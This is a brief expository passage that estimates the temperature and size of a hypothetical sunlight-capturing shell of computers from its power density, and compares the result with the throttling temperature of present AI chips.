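Power density would determine the size of even this machine. A shell of computers that captured all the sunlight at the Earth's distance would have to radiate 1,361 watts from each square metre of its outer surface. Its temperature would be about 394 kelvin (121 °C), well above the roughly 85 °C at which present AI chips automatically slow down. To run at 27 °C, the shell would need to be 1.7 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, beyond the average distance of Mars, and a signal would take 28 minutes to cross it.
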